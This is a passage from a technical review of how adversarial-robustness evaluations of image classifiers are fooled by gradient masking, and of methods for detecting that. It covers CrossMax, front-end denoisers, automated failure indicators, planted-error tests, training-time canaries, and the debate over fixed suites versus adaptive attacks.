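| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
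| Same, on a simplified copy of the model | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a simplified copy of the model. The defence combines its layers with a rule called CrossMax, which rescales the logits and then takes the third-highest score for each class. CrossMax masks the gradients, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a plain average, attacked this copy, and tested the adversarial examples on the original model.

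The figures come from 100 test images per dataset, so the 11% has a standard error of about three percentage points, which is too small to explain a 50-point gap. The recognisable features turned out to be poor evidence of robustness, since a model can have interpretable gradients and still have almost none.

This re-evaluation also shows that a faulty adaptive attack can make a defence look weaker than it is. The first version of the attack ran in several stages, and its code measured each stage's change from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image. The final changes were therefore up to ten times larger than the budget allowed. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the mistake. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the adversarial images from their PGD attack to disk and checked them with a separate program.

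### Masking without any suspicious component

Most of these defences contain a part that an experienced evaluator would distrust, such as rounding, random noise or a loop. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found severe masking in a model with no such part. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only this front end on adversarial examples, very slowly and for at most one pass through the data. The combined model is fully differentiable, and the front end barely changes the image.

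With a ResNet-18 as the classifier behind its front end, the model kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack's gradient attacks. The Square Attack, AutoAttack's gradient-free component, cut accuracy to 1%, and BPDA, which ignored the front end when computing gradients, cut it to zero. A full AutoAttack run would therefore have shown that the model was not robust.

Boytsov and colleagues then removed that protection by building three such models and using one, chosen at random, to answer each query. The Square Attack keeps a change to the image if it lowers the correct class's lead, but when the network varies between queries, the lead can fall for reasons unrelated to the change. The table shows the results of attacks with a budget of 8/255 on classifiers that had already had some adversarial training at a budget of 2/255.

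| Model | Clean | After the gradient attacks | After the Square Attack as well | Attack that bypasses the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| One of three at random | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

AutoAttack's version for randomised models leaves out the Square Attack, so an evaluator who followed the software's recommendation would have stopped at 92.4%, far above the top RobustBench score. RobustBench excludes such models, but anyone can run AutoAttack on them, as Boytsov and colleagues did before they knew it could fail.

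Randomness alone did not cause this. They also made random ensembles from three kinds of network without front ends. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of these ensembles to between 29% and 47%, slightly below the members' average accuracy when PGD attacked them one at a time.

### Warning signs in a suite's own results

An evaluator can often detect masking from results that a suite already produces, because some patterns should not occur if the attacks work.

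A single-step attack such as FGSM should not break more images than an iterative attack such as PGD, because PGD could take the same step and then continue from there. If FGSM does break more, PGD has probably got stuck or contains a bug.

Black-box attacks and random noise should not beat gradient attacks, because a white-box attacker has the model's outputs as well as its gradients. Boytsov and colleagues found this normal order on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 without a front end, which had 42% accuracy under ordinary PGD and 53% under a version that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. With the front end, the order reversed, and the figures were 88% and 5%. The developers of thermometer encoding reported a similar reversal, with 80% accuracy under their white-box attack and 67% on examples made on a different network. To check with pure noise, Carlini and colleagues suggest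 trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images.

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is large enough to turn every image grey, so accuracy should fall to the level of guessing, but the paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% at that budget. An attack that still fails with no limit on the change is faulty. The front-end models of Boytsov and colleagues kept some accuracy even at a budget of 1, which covers the whole range of pixel values.

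Adding steps to an attack should eventually stop lowering accuracy. If doubling the number of steps still lowers it, the search had not finished, and the measured accuracy depends on when the evaluator stopped it. The original test of the ensemble diversity defence used ten steps of ε/10, so a pixel could move from its starting value to the edge of its allowed range only if every step went in the same direction. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, raising the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%, and running the attack twice more lowered it to 7%. The Brendel–Bethge attack broke the remaining images. Carlini and colleagues add that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

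If a model is randomised, the evaluator can also fix the random choices and attack again. If the attack still fails, something other than the randomness is stopping it, and adding EOT won't be enough.

These signs can be faint or absent. The Square Attack, run after the gradient attacks, lowered the accuracy of the random ensemble of front-end models by only 1.6 points, compared with 51 points for a single network. Carlini and colleagues warn that a worthless defence could probably meet every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest defences don't meet them all.

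### Checking the attack automatically

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) turned many of these signs into six measurements that a program can make on each image.

| What the program detects | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| The loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 random points very close by | EOT |
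| The attack found an error on the way but returned a later point that is not one | Return the best point |
| The loss still improved noticeably in the last ten steps | More or larger steps |
| The example fools a simplified copy of the model but not the model itself | A closer copy or a different loss |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

They applied these checks to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. The original attacks had left the defences with 32% to 95% accuracy. Each of those evaluations set off at least one alarm, and after the remedies no defence kept more than 9% accuracy. The checks raised no alarms on two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network. The program can't apply the remedies in the last two rows, because someone has to work out which loss or copy suits the defence.

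The sixth check may be too sensitive. It flagged all six further robust models that Pintor and colleagues tested with Auto-PGD, including the network by Carmon and colleagues, and they concluded that those evaluations were unreliable. With no limit on the change, Auto-PGD failed on three or four of ten images on Carmon's network. Yet AutoAttack's figure was the lowest that RobustBench listed for that network in 2026. An unlimited attack can get stuck far from the original image, in places that an attack limited to 8/255 never reaches, so a failure there is a reason to look more closely but weak evidence that the figure at 8/255 is badly wrong.

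### Planting an error that the attack must find

The evaluator can also test an attack on a model that is certain to have adversarial examples. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build such a model from the defence itself:

1. Take a test image and draw random points around it, some well inside the allowed region and some on its edge.
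2. Run all the points through every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the image and the inner points and one for the edge points. Skip the image if the layer cannot separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on this new model, starting from the image. Every edge point is an error within the budget, so a strong enough attack should find one.
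5. Give random search about as many tries. If it succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test was too easy.

The method does not change the earlier layers, so masking in them still hinders the attack. An attack passes if it finds an error for at least 95% of the images.

The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defences failed a test of whether they could find planted errors. Researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. The first was a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, on which the original attack found the planted errors for only 4% of images. The code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted error and reduced the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at most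 1%. The second was a detector with a claimed accuracy of 99%. Its developers' attack had ignored the detector, and an attack that took it into account reduced the accuracy to less than 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack moved each image away from the label the model predicted instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistake. The test couldn't reveal this flaw because the planted model makes no mistakes on clean images. In the other, random search succeeded on more than 75% of images, which made the test too easy.

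Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The test also needs changes for models with a nonlinear last layer, and may be impossible to apply to some models. It can still save a lot of effort. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, the original evaluation code passed on only 60% of images, which was a clear warning before anyone had designed a new attack.

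### Planting false labels in the training data

In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026), Jung and Szyller also plant examples, called canaries, but they use them to find where a defence is weakest, keeping the attack fixed. They choose training images close to the decision boundary, give each one the label of the most likely wrong class, and train the defended model on the altered data. When the model has learned a canary's false label, they use a 20-step PGD attack to try to restore the true one.

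False labels were planted on 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 1% of the set. A network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues learned the false label for 337 of them, and PGD restored the true label on 307 of those (91.1%). With the same budget, an attack on ordinary test images succeeded on 36.8%. The table compares this network with two variants of adversarial training, MART and TRADES.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Ordinary attack success | False labels learned | True labels restored |
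|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry et al. | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.4% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.6% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.0% | 64.29% |

The two success rates measure different things. An ordinary attack pushes an image away from its true label, while the audit pushes one back towards it. Similar training images with correct labels may make pushing it back easier. Jung and Szyller also chose images near the boundary, so the 91.1% does not mean that the network's real robust accuracy is 9%.

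Jung and Szyller point out that three methods that look alike on standard measures differ in the last column. Much of that difference depends on how many false labels each network learned. PGD restored the true label on 61% of all 500 planted images for Mądry's method, 63% for TRADES and 71% for MART, so the first two are almost equal.

The audit requires a new training run with altered data, so it tests a training method rather than a finished model. It also can't show that an attack is weak, because masked gradients could stop PGD from restoring the true labels too. Jung and Szyller present it as a complement to standard tests.

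### The case for fixed suites and the case for adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, and that defence developers should move results from standard attacks to an appendix. They say that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack's developers had tested four of the thirteen defences. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two of these, while the hand-made attacks broke both completely. AutoAttack can't run directly on many of the other defences, such as those that reject inputs.

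One argument for fixed suites is that the result of an adaptive attack depends on the evaluator. Most of the developers in the 2020 study had tried an adaptive attack and failed, and a developer whose attack fails has little incentive to look for a better one. If two defences keep 50% and 40% accuracy under different adaptive attacks, the gap may reflect the evaluators' skill. A fixed suite applies the same attacks to every model, and evaluators can't weaken it by choosing a poor step size.

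Fixed suites also take less time and computation than adaptive attacks. Carlini and colleagues report that re-implementing the 2018 defences took five times as long as attacking them. The attack on k-winners-take-all averaged across 20,000 nearby points at each of 100 steps. That is two million model evaluations per image, hundreds of times as many as AutoAttack uses. Boytsov and colleagues call automatic evaluation a useful baseline despite their own results.

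Although AutoAttack is fixed, a developer can tune a defence until AutoAttack fails, even unintentionally. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to a test set that the developer has not yet used. If the developer changes the defence afterwards, someone has to design a new attack.

Evaluators can run the fixed suite for comparison, add an adaptive attack, and count an image as broken if either succeeds, because both tests give upper bounds on the same true robust accuracy. The adaptive attack seems to matter most for defences that rely on something other than adversarial training. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues could not lower the robust accuracy claimed for Mądry's adversarially trained network, and AutoAttack later lowered it by only three points. But Talluri cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues that found gradient masking in TRADES, a form of adversarial training, at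 some training settings.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) reports robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 for a network of coupled oscillators with random starting states. Both figures are above those of the RobustBench leaders, and the training used no adversarial examples. The main evidence comes from AutoAttack's version for randomised models, with 20 gradients averaged per step. The paper also reports results for PGD, the Square Attack and examples transferred from a ResNet-50. However, a ResNet-50 is very different from the oscillator network, and Carlini and colleagues advise making transfer examples on a model as similar as possible to the defended one. The claim may hold, but *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* and the front-end ensembles also did well under AutoAttack, so these figures alone are not enough to confirm it.

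### Automating the adaptive part

Some tools try to narrow the gap between the two approaches. Adaptive AutoAttack searches over many attack settings and losses for each model. According to Pintor and colleagues, it beats AutoAttack but takes far more computation. AUTO-ART, Talluri's testing framework, screens models for gradient masking before running computationally intensive attacks, and 92% of the cases it flags are correct. That figure doesn't measure how many masked models the screening misses, which matters more to an evaluator relying on it.

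These tools choose among attacks that people have already written. Language-model agents could go further, because they can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it. Talluri describes a 2025 benchmark, led by Nicholas Carlini, that tested this. The best agent broke 75% of defences written as simplified exercises, but only 13% of defences in researchers' own code. A stronger language model broke 54% and 21% respectively. Models have become much better at long programming tasks since then, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. If an agent fails to break a defence, the evaluator still needs to check, for example with planted errors, that the agent's attack was strong enough.
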